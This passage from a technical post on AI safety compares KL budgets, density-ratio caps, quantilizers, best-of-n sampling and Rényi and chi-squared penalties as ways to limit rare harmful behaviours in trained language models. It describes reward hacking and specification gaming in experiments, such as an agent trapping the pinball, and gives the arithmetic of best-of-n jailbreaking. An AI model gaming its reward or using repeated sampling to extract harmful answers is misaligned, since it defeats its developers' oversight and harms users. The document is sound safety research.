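A cap therefore protects against an event only when log C is well below log(1/p). A gap of 4.6 nats limits the event's probability to at most 1 percent, and a gap of 13.8 nats limits it to at most one in a million.

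A density-ratio cap allows a far higher reference probability than a KL budget does. For a KL budget of 10 nats to keep an event at or below 1 percent, the event's reference probability must be about 10⁻⁴³⁷ or less. With a density-ratio cap of 10 nats, one in 2.2 million is low enough. A developer could check that by sampling, since 6.6 million reference responses with no occurrences would support it with 95 percent confidence. A cap of 20 nats requires one in 49 billion, which is too rare to check this way in practice.

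Making the reference safer also helps much more under a cap than under a KL budget. If a developer makes a one-in-a-billion behavior a thousand times rarer in the reference, the highest probability the cap allows falls by a factor of a thousand, while the highest probability a 10-nat KL budget allows falls by only about a quarter.

Because the cap applies on every prompt rather than on average, a policy can't offset large deviations on a few prompts with small deviations on the rest. The behavior's overall rate across prompts can also rise at most C-fold.

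A KL penalty also caps the optimal policy's density ratio at exp(R/β) when rewards span a range of R. But for rewards between 0 and 1, a cap of 16 requires a β of 0.36, which is 360 times the value in DeepSeek's recipe.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers* proposed an agent whose design guarantees that it obeys a density-ratio cap. Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, worried that a powerful agent maximizing an imperfect score would find strange shortcuts its operators never considered.

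A quantilizer needs a reference distribution, a score and a fraction f. It works as follows:

1. Rank all possible responses from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list until the reference probabilities of the responses add up to f. If the last response would push the total above f, count only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Sample from this top fraction in proportion to the reference probabilities.

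Every response in the top fraction f has a density ratio of 1/f, except possibly the last, which has a lower ratio if only part of its probability fits in the fraction. All other responses have a ratio of zero. The ratio therefore never exceeds the cap C = 1/f, and the quantilizer's KL from the reference is at most log(1/f). At f = 1 the quantilizer matches the reference, and as f approaches zero it approaches a plain maximizer.

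We set f = 1 percent for the online shop. The table below gives the rates at which its reference offers vouchers and promises refunds, and we assume that no reply does both. Customers rate lifetime vouchers highest, then other large vouchers, ordinary vouchers, refunds, and then everything else.

The voucher replies together fill 0.1 percentage points of the top 1 percent. Refund promises fill the other 0.9 points, so the quantilizer drops the lowest-scoring tenth of those promises and everything that scores lower.

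| Reply | Reference | 1% quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| New voucher every month for life | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Other voucher worth more than the order | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Ordinary voucher | 0.1% | 10% |
| Refund promise | 1% | 90% |
| Anything else | 98.9% | 0% |

The quantilizer has completely changed the shop's replies, at a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Refund promises were too common in the reference for a cap of 100 to limit them. But the lifetime voucher is still very rare, even though it has the highest score. A policy with a KL budget of 4.6 nats could promise it in 25 percent of replies.

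Taylor had more capable agents in mind. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, suggests a reference that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it. Suppose an agent must reduce cancer rates. It could do so by spreading another deadly disease, so that fewer people live long enough to get cancer. A carelessly designed score might rank this plan very highly. If the plan has a one in a billion chance of being chosen under the human-like reference, a 1 percent quantilizer has at most a one in 10 million chance of choosing it.

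Quantilizing is also a way to make precise the older idea of satisficing, or choosing an action that is good enough. MIRI points out that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, since that is a very effective way to pass any threshold. A quantilizer can do this too, but the cap applies to this action as to any other, so the quantilizer will hardly ever hand a task to a maximizer if the reference hardly ever does.

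All of this depends on a suitable reference distribution. MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Expected cost and the best possible score

The guarantee for events extends to harms of different sizes. Let c(y) be the cost of response y. For an action in the world, the cost could be how much worse it is than doing nothing, or zero if it is no worse. As long as costs are never negative,

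Σ π(y) · c(y) ≤ C · Σ π0(y) · c(y).

The expected cost rises at most C-fold. For a quantilizer, MIRI puts this limit at 10 times the reference's expected cost when f is 10 percent, and 100 times when f is 1 percent. If we set the cost to 1 for responses in A and 0 for all others, we recover the bound on events.

If every lifetime voucher promise costs the shop $100,000, these promises cost it an average of $0.0001 per reply when replies come from the reference and $0.01 when they come from the 1 percent quantilizer.

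A KL budget does not cap the factor by which a policy can multiply the expected harm from an event. With 1 nat, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 5.9 percent, which multiplies the expected harm by 59 million. For rarer events, the factor is even larger.

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the highest score possible under its cap. Let Q be the quantilizer with f = 1/C, π any other policy that obeys the cap, U the score, and s the score at the bottom of the quantilizer's top fraction. Consider the sum

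Σ ( Q(y) − π(y) ) · ( U(y) − s ).

For responses that score above s, Q(y) is as large as the cap allows, so both factors are at least zero. For responses that score below s, Q(y) is zero, so both factors are at most zero. Every term is therefore at least zero, and so is the sum. The terms with s cancel because each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the sum equals Q's expected score minus π's. Therefore π's expected score cannot be higher than Q's.

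This becomes more useful when the score leaves something out. Suppose the true value of a response is U(y) − c(y), where c is an unknown, non-negative cost. We know only that the reference's expected cost is at most k, perhaps because people have acted in roughly this way for years without much harm. We want to know what true value a policy can guarantee.

In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the response with the policy's largest density ratio, ρ. If that response has reference probability π0(y), its cost can be k/π0(y), which makes the policy's expected cost ρ · k, the most the cost bound allows. Every policy therefore guarantees its expected score minus ρ · k, and the quantilizer guarantees the most among policies with the same largest ratio.

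We still have to choose f. Suppose the scores are normally distributed under the reference, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let k be 0.001 in the same units.

| Fraction f | Expected score | Largest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.10 | 2.57 |
| 0.3% | 3.05 | 0.33 | 2.72 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10.00 | −6.04 |

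The guarantee is best at an f of about 0.3 percent, which caps the density ratio at roughly 300. A smaller f raises the score only slowly, while the possible harm grows in proportion to 1/f.

The table shows the worst case, which is all one can guarantee without knowing which responses carry the hidden costs. If those costs fall mostly on responses that score badly, harder selection would do better than the table shows.

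The optimality theorem also rules out the kind of catastrophic Goodhart that Kwa and colleagues found under KL limits. Under a cap of C, the expected reward can't exceed the average over the top 1/C of the reference's responses, which is finite whenever the reference's own average is. Suppose the reference's rewards are always at least 1 and exceed any t > 1 with probability 1/t³, so that they average 1.5. With a cap of 16, no policy can average more than 3.8, whereas even a KL budget close to zero allows an arbitrarily high average.

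### Best-of-n sampling as a capped policy

A language model has too many possible responses to rank, but a quantilizer that works from a sample is easy to build. It draws 1,600 responses from the reference, ranks them, and returns one at random from the top 100. On average, 1,600p of the draws fall in A, and each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being returned. The probability of returning a response in A is therefore at most 16p, so the cap of 16 holds exactly, even though the procedure only estimates where the top 1/16 begins.

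Best-of-n sampling is the simplest case: draw n responses and return the one with the highest score. It can return a response in A only if at least one draw falls in A, so

q ≤ 1 − (1−p)ⁿ ≤ n · p.

The exact probabilities come from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Assume that no two responses have the same score, and let F(y) be the probability that a reference response scores no higher than y. The best of n draws scores no higher than y only if all n draws do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n draws score strictly below y gives

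πₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − ( F(y) − π0(y) )ⁿ.

Factoring the difference of nth powers shows that the density ratio is at most n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, which never exceeds n. With n = 16, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, the best response becomes up to 16 times as likely, and a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

If each single response is very improbable, the ratio is almost exactly n · Fⁿ⁻¹. The KL is then

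log n + (n−1) · average of log F = log n − (n−1)/n,

because log F averages −1/n over best-of-n responses. For n = 16, this comes to 1.84 nats.

Many papers used this formula as if it were exact, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n always finds the better one, the KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, yet the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error arises because best-of-n can draw the same output more than once. They show that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference model's most likely output. If no output has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error at n = 16 is less than 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore usually accurate enough for long texts, but it can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

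For comparison, the last column of the table gives the highest probability that any policy with the same KL as best-of-n can assign to a one-in-a-billion event.

| n | KL from the formula | Event under best-of-n, at most | Event under any policy with that KL, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 4 in a billion | 3.9% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 16 in a billion | 10% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 1 in 10 million | 20% |
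| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 1 in a million | 32% |
| 1 million | 12.8 nats | 0.1% | 65% |

Two policies with a KL of 1.84 nats can therefore differ by a factor of more than 6 million in how often they show a rare behavior. Researchers commonly compare alignment methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL, as Beirami and colleagues note. Best-of-16 and a trained policy can appear at the same point on such a plot, even though best-of-16 has a strict limit on rare behaviors and the trained policy has almost none.

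Best-of-n can still optimize strongly under the cap. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n response beats a fresh response from the reference at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94 percent for n = 16. When duplicates are unlikely, the rate is close to this limit, because the n samples and the fresh response are all equally likely to be the best. Beirami and colleagues conclude that fewer than 1,000 samples are enough for very good tradeoffs between win rate and KL.

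A quantilizer with f = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16 and does slightly better. Its responses all come from the top 6.25 percent, so they beat a fresh reference response 97 percent of the time. No policy with this cap can do better, but the quantilizer's KL is 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. The quantilizer therefore looks more efficient if we measure distance by the largest ratio, but less efficient if we measure it by KL.

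Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n also avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when rewards have heavy tails. They study rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls roughly as exp(−t^θ), where a θ below 1 means a heavy tail, and prove that the expected reward under best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from 16 samples to 1,000 raises this term about sixfold.

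But this bound offers little protection when n · p is close to 1 or higher. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n to jailbreak models, which means getting harmful answers despite their safety training. If a harmful answer appears on average once in 10,000 responses, an attacker who draws 10,000 responses and picks the most harmful one has a 63 percent chance of getting such an answer.

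The cap also applies to the sampling procedure and doesn't automatically carry over to a model trained on the results. Meta further trained Llama 2 on best-of-n responses, and several groups have trained models to imitate best-of-n directly, which avoids generating n responses for every query. A model trained this way can generalize from its examples, and the proof doesn't rule out some other behavior becoming much more than n times as likely.

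### The same two limits in finance

Banks and insurers face a similar problem when they don't fully trust their estimates of how likely various losses are. They start with a reference distribution of losses and look for the highest expected loss among all distributions close enough to it. Defining "close enough" with a density-ratio cap gives one standard risk measure, and defining it with a KL budget gives another.

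Conditional value-at-risk at level α is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) expresses it as the highest expected loss over all distributions whose density ratio to the reference is at most 1/α. This is the quantilizer's optimality theorem with losses in place of scores, since the distribution that reaches this maximum is a quantilizer that ranks outcomes by loss, and its expected loss is the average over the worst fraction α.

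Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced the measure that corresponds to a KL budget. For a loss X, the entropic value-at-risk is the highest expected loss among distributions whose KL from the reference is at most log(1/α). *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives an equivalent formula:

minimum over t > 0 of (1/t) · ( log E[exp(tX)] + log(1/α) ),

where E is the average under the reference. It follows from the identity for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with X as the reward and t = 1/β. That identity shows that no distribution's expected loss can exceed its KL divided by t, plus (1/t) · log E[exp(tX)]. Substituting the KL limit and choosing the best t gives the formula. The worst-case distribution is again an exponential tilt of the reference.

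At α = 1, both measures equal the ordinary expected loss because they allow no departure from the reference. As α approaches zero, both approach the largest loss possible under the reference. Delbaen (2015) notes this limit for the entropic measure in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*. Neither measure accounts for losses that have zero probability under the reference. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* calls this a blind spot of the entropic measure.

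For the same α, the entropic value-at-risk of a loss is at least as high as its conditional value-at-risk, because every distribution that meets the density-ratio cap also meets the KL budget. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (2026) credits this ordering to Ahmadi-Javid.

The gap between the entropic and conditional value-at-risk depends on the distribution of the loss. When α is 5 percent, the cap is 20 and the KL budget is 3.0 nats. For a normally distributed loss with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the conditional value-at-risk is then 2.06 and the entropic value-at-risk is 2.45, which is 19 percent higher. For an insurer that must pay $1 billion if a one-in-a-billion event happens, and nothing otherwise, the expected loss is $1, the conditional value-at-risk is $20, and the entropic value-at-risk is about $166 million.

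Using a density-ratio cap instead of a KL budget can greatly change the probability of a rare disaster while barely changing the average of a bell-shaped score. A developer who tracks only average reward may therefore see hardly any difference between the two.

An insurer may welcome a very high figure for rare disasters as cautious, because it only describes a danger that someone else might bring about, but for a developer the same figure describes what the policy can do within its budget.

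Ahmadi-Javid showed that a broad class of optimization problems that are intractable with the conditional measure can be solved efficiently with the entropic measure. He also defined a larger family of risk measures that contains both. Its other members correspond to other ways of measuring the distance from the reference.

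## Rényi and chi-squared limits between KL and a cap

With a limit of 10 nats, a one-in-a-billion behavior can reach a probability of 52 percent under KL but only 0.0022 percent under a density-ratio cap. Rényi divergences fall between these two measures. At order 2, the same limit allows 0.47 percent.

### A bound for every order

Write ρ(y) for the density ratio π(y)/π0(y) and D for the Rényi divergence of order α. The earlier formula then becomes

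Σ π0(y) · ρ(y)^α = exp((α−1) · D).

The probability of A under the trained policy is the sum of π0(y) · ρ(y) over the responses in A. For α above 1, Hölder's inequality bounds this by a product of two factors:

π(A) ≤ ( Σ π0(y) · ρ(y)^α )^(1/α) · ( Σ π0(y) )^((α−1)/α), with both sums over A.

The first sum is at most exp((α−1) · D), and the second is p. Therefore

π(A) ≤ ( exp(D) · p )^((α−1)/α).

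As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 1 and the bound becomes the cap's bound, exp(D) · p. As α falls to 1, the exponent goes to 0 and the bound rises to 1, so this formula gives no useful bound for KL.

The exact maximum is slightly lower than Hölder's bound. We can find it by sorting responses into "A" and "not A", as we did for KL. For order 2 it is

q = p + √( p(1−p) · (exp(D) − 1) ).

For a one-in-a-billion event, the highest possible probabilities are:

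| Order | Limit of 1 nat | Limit of 10 nats | Limit of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 5.9% | 52% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 2.4% | 29% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.0041% | 0.47% | 70% |
| 10 | 2 in 100 million | 0.0064% | 52% |
| Infinity (cap) | 2.7 in a billion | 0.0022% | 49% |

An order-2 limit gives much of a cap's protection at 1 nat but little at 20 nats, where even the cap is weak. An order-2 limit of 10 nats keeps an event's probability at or below 1 percent only if its reference probability is at most one in 220 million. A cap of 10 nats allows a reference probability about 100 times higher, while a KL limit of 10 nats requires one no higher than 10⁻⁴³⁷. Making the event a thousand times rarer in the reference lowers its maximum probability under the order-2 limit by a factor of 32.

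The order matters most when a policy has a huge density ratio on a small share of its responses. Suppose a behavior appears in one in a billion of the reference's responses. A policy that shows it in 1 percent of responses, and otherwise follows the reference, has a KL of 0.15 nats, an order-2 divergence of 11.5 nats and a max-divergence of 16.1 nats. Best-of-16 sampling has much more even ratios. Its order-2 divergence is at most 2.11 nats, by a formula that Zhang and colleagues derive, compared with 1.84 for KL and 2.77 for max-divergence.

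### How the optimal policy changes with the order

Under a KL limit, the optimal policy weights responses by an exponential of their reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that under a limit of order α above 1, the optimal density ratio is proportional to

(r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below it.

The size of the limit determines t. At order 2, the ratio grows in proportion to the reward above the threshold. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, every response above the threshold gets the same ratio, and the policy becomes a quantilizer. As α falls to 1, the exponent grows without bound and the power function approaches an exponential, because (1 + x/k)^k approaches e^x as k grows.

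The next table compares three responses with rewards 1, 10 and 100 points above the threshold. It gives each one's density ratio relative to that of the first response. KL has no threshold, so its row uses the same differences in reward, with β = 1.

| Limit | 1 point above | 10 points above | 100 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1 | 8,100 | 10⁴³ |
| Order 1.5 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Order 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
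| Order 11 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| Cap | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Extreme rewards have less influence because the weights grow as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. Zhang and colleagues credit the threshold with limiting that influence, but it removes only low rewards.

At every order, there is an exception when the limit is at least log(1/m), where m is the combined reference probability of the highest-scoring responses. The optimal policy then produces only those responses.

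Taylor had proposed this family in an early post, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*. Her agent maximizes a score while trying to keep a low Rényi divergence from a base distribution, such as a model of what a human would do. It falls between imitating the human and maximizing the score alone, and at infinite order it is a quantilizer.

Her post also raises an objection. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't do it the way the human does. If we train the AI to imitate how the human fills in the grid, the imitation will usually fail. A quantilizer that uses this imitation as its reference will usually fail too, unless f is very small. An agent with a lower order may solve the puzzle, but we then have little assurance that it does so in a human-like way.

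The limit applies equally to rare solutions and rare disasters. Taylor thought another method might be needed to make the AI solve the problem in a human-like way.

### What a limit guarantees about reward

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (ρ − 1)² under the reference. It equals exp(D) − 1, where D is the order-2 Rényi divergence, so a hard limit on one is also a hard limit on the other.

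The policy's gain in expected reward over the reference is Σ π0(y) · (ρ(y) − 1) · (r(y) − m), where m is the reference's mean reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum:

gain ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of the reward under the reference).

An order-2 Rényi limit of 0.1 nats allows a gain of at most 0.32 standard deviations, a limit of 1 nat allows 1.3, and a limit of 10 nats allows 148. This bound holds whenever the reward has finite variance. For example, a heavy-tailed reward that is always at least 1 and exceeds any t > 1 with probability 1/t³ has a standard deviation of 0.87, so an order-2 limit of 0.1 nats allows a gain of at most 0.28. Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL limit of the same size puts no bound on the gain.

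Zhang and colleagues prove a different guarantee, for rewards whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as roughly exp(−t^θ). If C is the scale of the reward, the gain is at most

C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D + c)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where D is the Rényi divergence and c depends on α and θ. For large limits, this grows as a power of D, while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows exponentially. But the constants are large. With α = 2 and θ = 1/2, the conditions in the paper make c at least 9.1, so the bound exceeds 300 times C even when D is close to zero. It rules out an unlimited gain without giving a useful figure for a small budget.

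### Experiments with artificial heavy tails

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties of orders ranging from 1, which is KL, to 10 on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained it with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps, using a small reward model as the training signal and a stronger one to approximate true quality.

Ordinary rewards looked light-tailed, so the researchers made them heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a reward of 3 becomes 6,561. They say they constructed these tails as a stress test and don't claim that the original reward model has them.

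With KL and the transformed rewards, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward kept rising. At orders 2 to 10, the score usually rose and then leveled off. The token attacks on a reward model, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, showed the same contrast, with quality approaching a plateau at orders 2 and 4.

They also added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward. Quality remained stable, but these runs used only Rényi orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, so there was no KL run (order 1) to compare them with.

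All these experiments used β = 1, which biases the comparison against KL. The Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the same policy receives at least as large a penalty at a higher order. The higher-order runs therefore had stronger regularization overall, and a KL run with a larger β might also have avoided the collapse.

Plots of quality against training reward partly avoid this problem because they compare runs at the same reward. At order 2 and above, quality kept rising with the training reward over the range the researchers observed. But a strong penalty can stop a policy before it reaches the rewards at which quality would fall. A fair test would tune β separately for each order.

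### Why a Rényi penalty can fail where a limit works

These experiments also used penalties on the Rényi divergence, while the guarantees are for hard limits. For rare behaviors, this difference can be decisive.

Suppose a behavior with probability one in a billion under the reference earns Δ more reward than everything else. A policy that always shows this behavior has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference, the same as its KL divergence. With a penalty of β times either divergence, this policy therefore scores higher than the reference once Δ exceeds 20.7β.

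The optimal policy changes even more abruptly than under KL. As the reward lead passes that value, the probability of the behavior jumps from about 10 in a billion to 1. With a KL penalty, the probability instead rises from 1 percent at a lead of 16.1β to 99 percent at 25.3β.

The jump comes from the logarithm in the Rényi formula. Once q is well above √p, the order-2 divergence is approximately log(q²/p), so doubling q adds only about 1.4 nats, whether q goes from 0.1 to 0.2 percent or from 50 to 100 percent. The second doubling gains much more reward, so if the early doublings are worth the added divergence, an optimizer should continue until the behavior is certain.

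A hard order-2 limit of 10 nats would hold this behavior at 0.47 percent, but no value of β makes an order-2 penalty produce that policy. To get the protection in the first table, a developer therefore needs to enforce the limit directly or use a penalty that grows faster.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

A penalty on the chi-squared divergence itself grows faster because it has no logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use this penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* to modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

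Under a KL penalty with weight β, the log of the density ratio ρ between the optimal policy and the reference policy equals the reward divided by β, plus a constant. DPO therefore treats β · log ρ as the reward and fits it to people's preferences. Huang and colleagues replace log ρ with ρ + log ρ, which changes one line of code and corresponds to penalizing half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL. They keep the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set some responses' probabilities to exactly zero, where the formula no longer holds.

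For rewards that span a range of R, the mixed penalty lowers the limit on the optimal policy's density ratio from exp(R/β) to roughly 1 + R/β. Let a one-in-a-billion behavior earn 1 and everything else earn 0:

| β | Probability under a KL penalty | Probability under the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 33% | 18 in a billion |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% | 1 in a million |

At β = 0.001, a KL penalty barely restrains a policy, but the mixed penalty acts on the optimal policy like a density-ratio cap of about 1,000.

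Huang and colleagues also prove a guarantee for learning from limited data. For any comparison policy, let K be the average of its density ratio over its own responses, which equals 1 + χ². With n preference pairs from the reference and a suitable β, the trained policy's true reward falls short of the comparison policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(K/n). For standard DPO, the guarantee instead depends on the largest K among all policies the model could represent.

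K also equals exp(D), where D is the order-2 Rényi divergence. A comparison policy with D = 10 nats has K of about 22,000 and needs about 1,100 times as much data as one with D = 3 nats for the same guarantee. A policy that always shows a one-in-a-billion behavior has K equal to a billion. It needs so much data because a dataset drawn from the reference hardly ever contains the behavior, and so gives almost no evidence about the behavior's true reward.

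The theorem assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the trained model can represent the optimal policy. The ideal β also depends on K, which a developer wouldn't normally know. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to noisy or private preference data.

### Penalties for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the chi-squared divergence by a different argument. They call the reward used in training a proxy and assume only that it has a positive correlation c with the true reward under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy.

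One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when everyone drives normally. But a policy that maximizes average speed learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway move quickly while the others wait indefinitely.

Their theorem gives a lower limit on the true reward. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference. Then

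gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy reward − √((1−c²) · χ²) ) / c.

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above. If we subtract c times the true reward from the proxy reward, with both measured in standard deviations, the remainder has variance 1 − c² under the reference. The policy can therefore raise the remainder's average by at most √((1−c²) · χ²), and any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

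By the same bound, the proxy can gain at most √χ². With χ² = 1, the largest guaranteed true gain is therefore 0.63 standard deviations if the correlation is 0.9, and 0.27 if it is 0.5.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a penalty of λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1−c²). A policy that always shows a one-in-a-billion behavior gets a penalty of 31,600λ, compared with 20.7β under KL. But the guarantee is about average reward, so a policy can satisfy it while making a rare harm more frequent if other gains make up for the harm.

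For agents that act over many steps, one approach applies the divergence to the situations and actions the agent encounters, rather than to its choice of action in each situation. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy stayed close to it in every choice, but the patient's glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The two approaches are equivalent for a language model that gives a single response.

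The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The researchers chose the best penalty coefficient for each method.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
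| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented reward hacking. Chi-squared did better in every row, but its lead of 0.13 for the language model was smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27. The researchers also tested penalties on action choices alone and on situations alone. Across all 13 comparisons, chi-squared had the higher median in eight and KL in five.

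Tuning each method separately makes this comparison fairer than one with β = 1 throughout. But the researchers used true reward to pick the coefficients, and a developer normally can't measure true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

### Measures that are weaker than KL

Changing the divergence can also remove protection that KL provides. Raising an event's probability from p to q requires a total variation distance of at least q − p. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows any behavior's probability to rise by 10 percentage points, even if it has zero probability under the reference. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same distance wherever it goes, so the optimizer moves all of that amount to the actions with the highest reward, as in the theorem by Cohen and colleagues.

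Reversing the KL has a similar effect, because a behavior the reference almost never shows has almost no weight in KL(π0‖π). Machine learning papers often call KL(π0‖π) the forward KL and the usual penalty the reverse KL. The minimum forward KL needed to raise a rare event's probability from p to q is close to log(1/(1−q)), which doesn't depend on p.

| Reference probability p | Total variation at q = 99% | KL(π0‖π) at q = 99% | KL(π‖π0) at q = 99% |
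|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.989 | 4.6 nats | 6.8 nats |
| One in a billion | 0.99 | 4.6 nats | 20.5 nats |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.99 | 4.6 nats | 228 nats |

The 4.6 nats come from moving probability away from the reference's usual responses, regardless of where it goes. Rényi divergences of order below 1 have the same weakness. At order 1/2, making an event near-certain also takes about 4.6 nats, however rare it was under the reference. A comment on Taylor's post notes that order 0 allows almost pure maximization, because a policy can choose the highest-scoring response nearly every time and still have zero divergence if it occasionally samples from the reference.

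*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the optimal policy under penalties of this kind. It also proves that its learning algorithms approach the optimum efficiently for a broad class of divergences, including both directions of KL. The efficiency result concerns how fast training reaches the penalized optimum, and that optimum may still make a rare behavior common.

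With the forward KL as the penalty, their formula implies that a behavior earning Δ more reward than everything else has a probability of about 1 − β/Δ once Δ exceeds β. A one-in-a-billion behavior then reaches 50 percent when Δ is only 2β, compared with 20.7β under the usual penalty.

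## What density-ratio caps cost and where they fail

A density-ratio cap limits useful behaviors as strictly as harmful ones. If the reference solves a task once in a million attempts, a policy with a cap of C = 1,000 solves it at most once in a thousand. A KL budget of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats allows a success rate of up to 55 percent.

### Rare successes and hidden benefits

Solving that task half the time requires a cap of 500,000, which would also allow a one-in-a-billion disaster to occur once in 2,000 responses. If a policy uses the whole cap on success, its worst possible ratio of disasters to successes equals the reference's, which here is one per thousand. A cap is therefore useful for a task only if the reference succeeds far more often than it does harm.

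Training the reference on demonstrations first can help. If this raises the success rate from one in a million to one in ten, a cap of 5 is enough to reach 50 percent, and a one-in-a-billion disaster stays at or below 5 in a billion. This works only if the demonstrations don't also make the disaster more common, because the cap only limits changes from the new reference.

A cap also doesn't stop a good behavior from disappearing. Suppose 1 percent of the online shop's reference replies warn that a damaged battery can catch fire, and customers rate these replies poorly. A quantilizer drops them, which raises the share of replies without the warning from 99 to 100 percent, a density ratio of only 1.01.

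Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what this means for Taylor's guarantee. Carey splits true performance into a score that the agent knows and a hidden part that it doesn't. Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden part is never positive. If it can be as high as b, and its average under the reference is at least −k, a quantilizer's average hidden reward can be as low as

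−( k + (1−f) · b ) / f.

With f = 1 percent, b = 1 and k = 0, this is −99. It happens if the 99 percent of actions that the quantilizer drops each have a hidden benefit of 1, and the 1 percent it keeps each have a hidden harm of 99.

If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the reference has any guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, either imitation or plain maximization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. Quantilization is the best choice only when the main worry is hidden harm.

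### Quantilizers in experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from true performance.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Score given to the agent | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance moved |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

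Each quantilizer was a neural network that learned to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations, with f ranging from 50 percent down to 1 percent. Carey ran five random seeds and compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the score.

The maximizing agents scored well but had poor true performance. In Hopper the agent leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball it trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in all three tasks. Only the 1 percent quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey says in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but this is mostly untrue for imitation.

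Quantilization worked best in Hopper, even though the theoretical guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part is never positive. Scarce data may be part of the reason, since the top 1 percent of demonstrations is about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey points out that the quantilizers learned from samples and only approximated the intended distribution, so the guarantee didn't strictly cover them even in Video Pinball.

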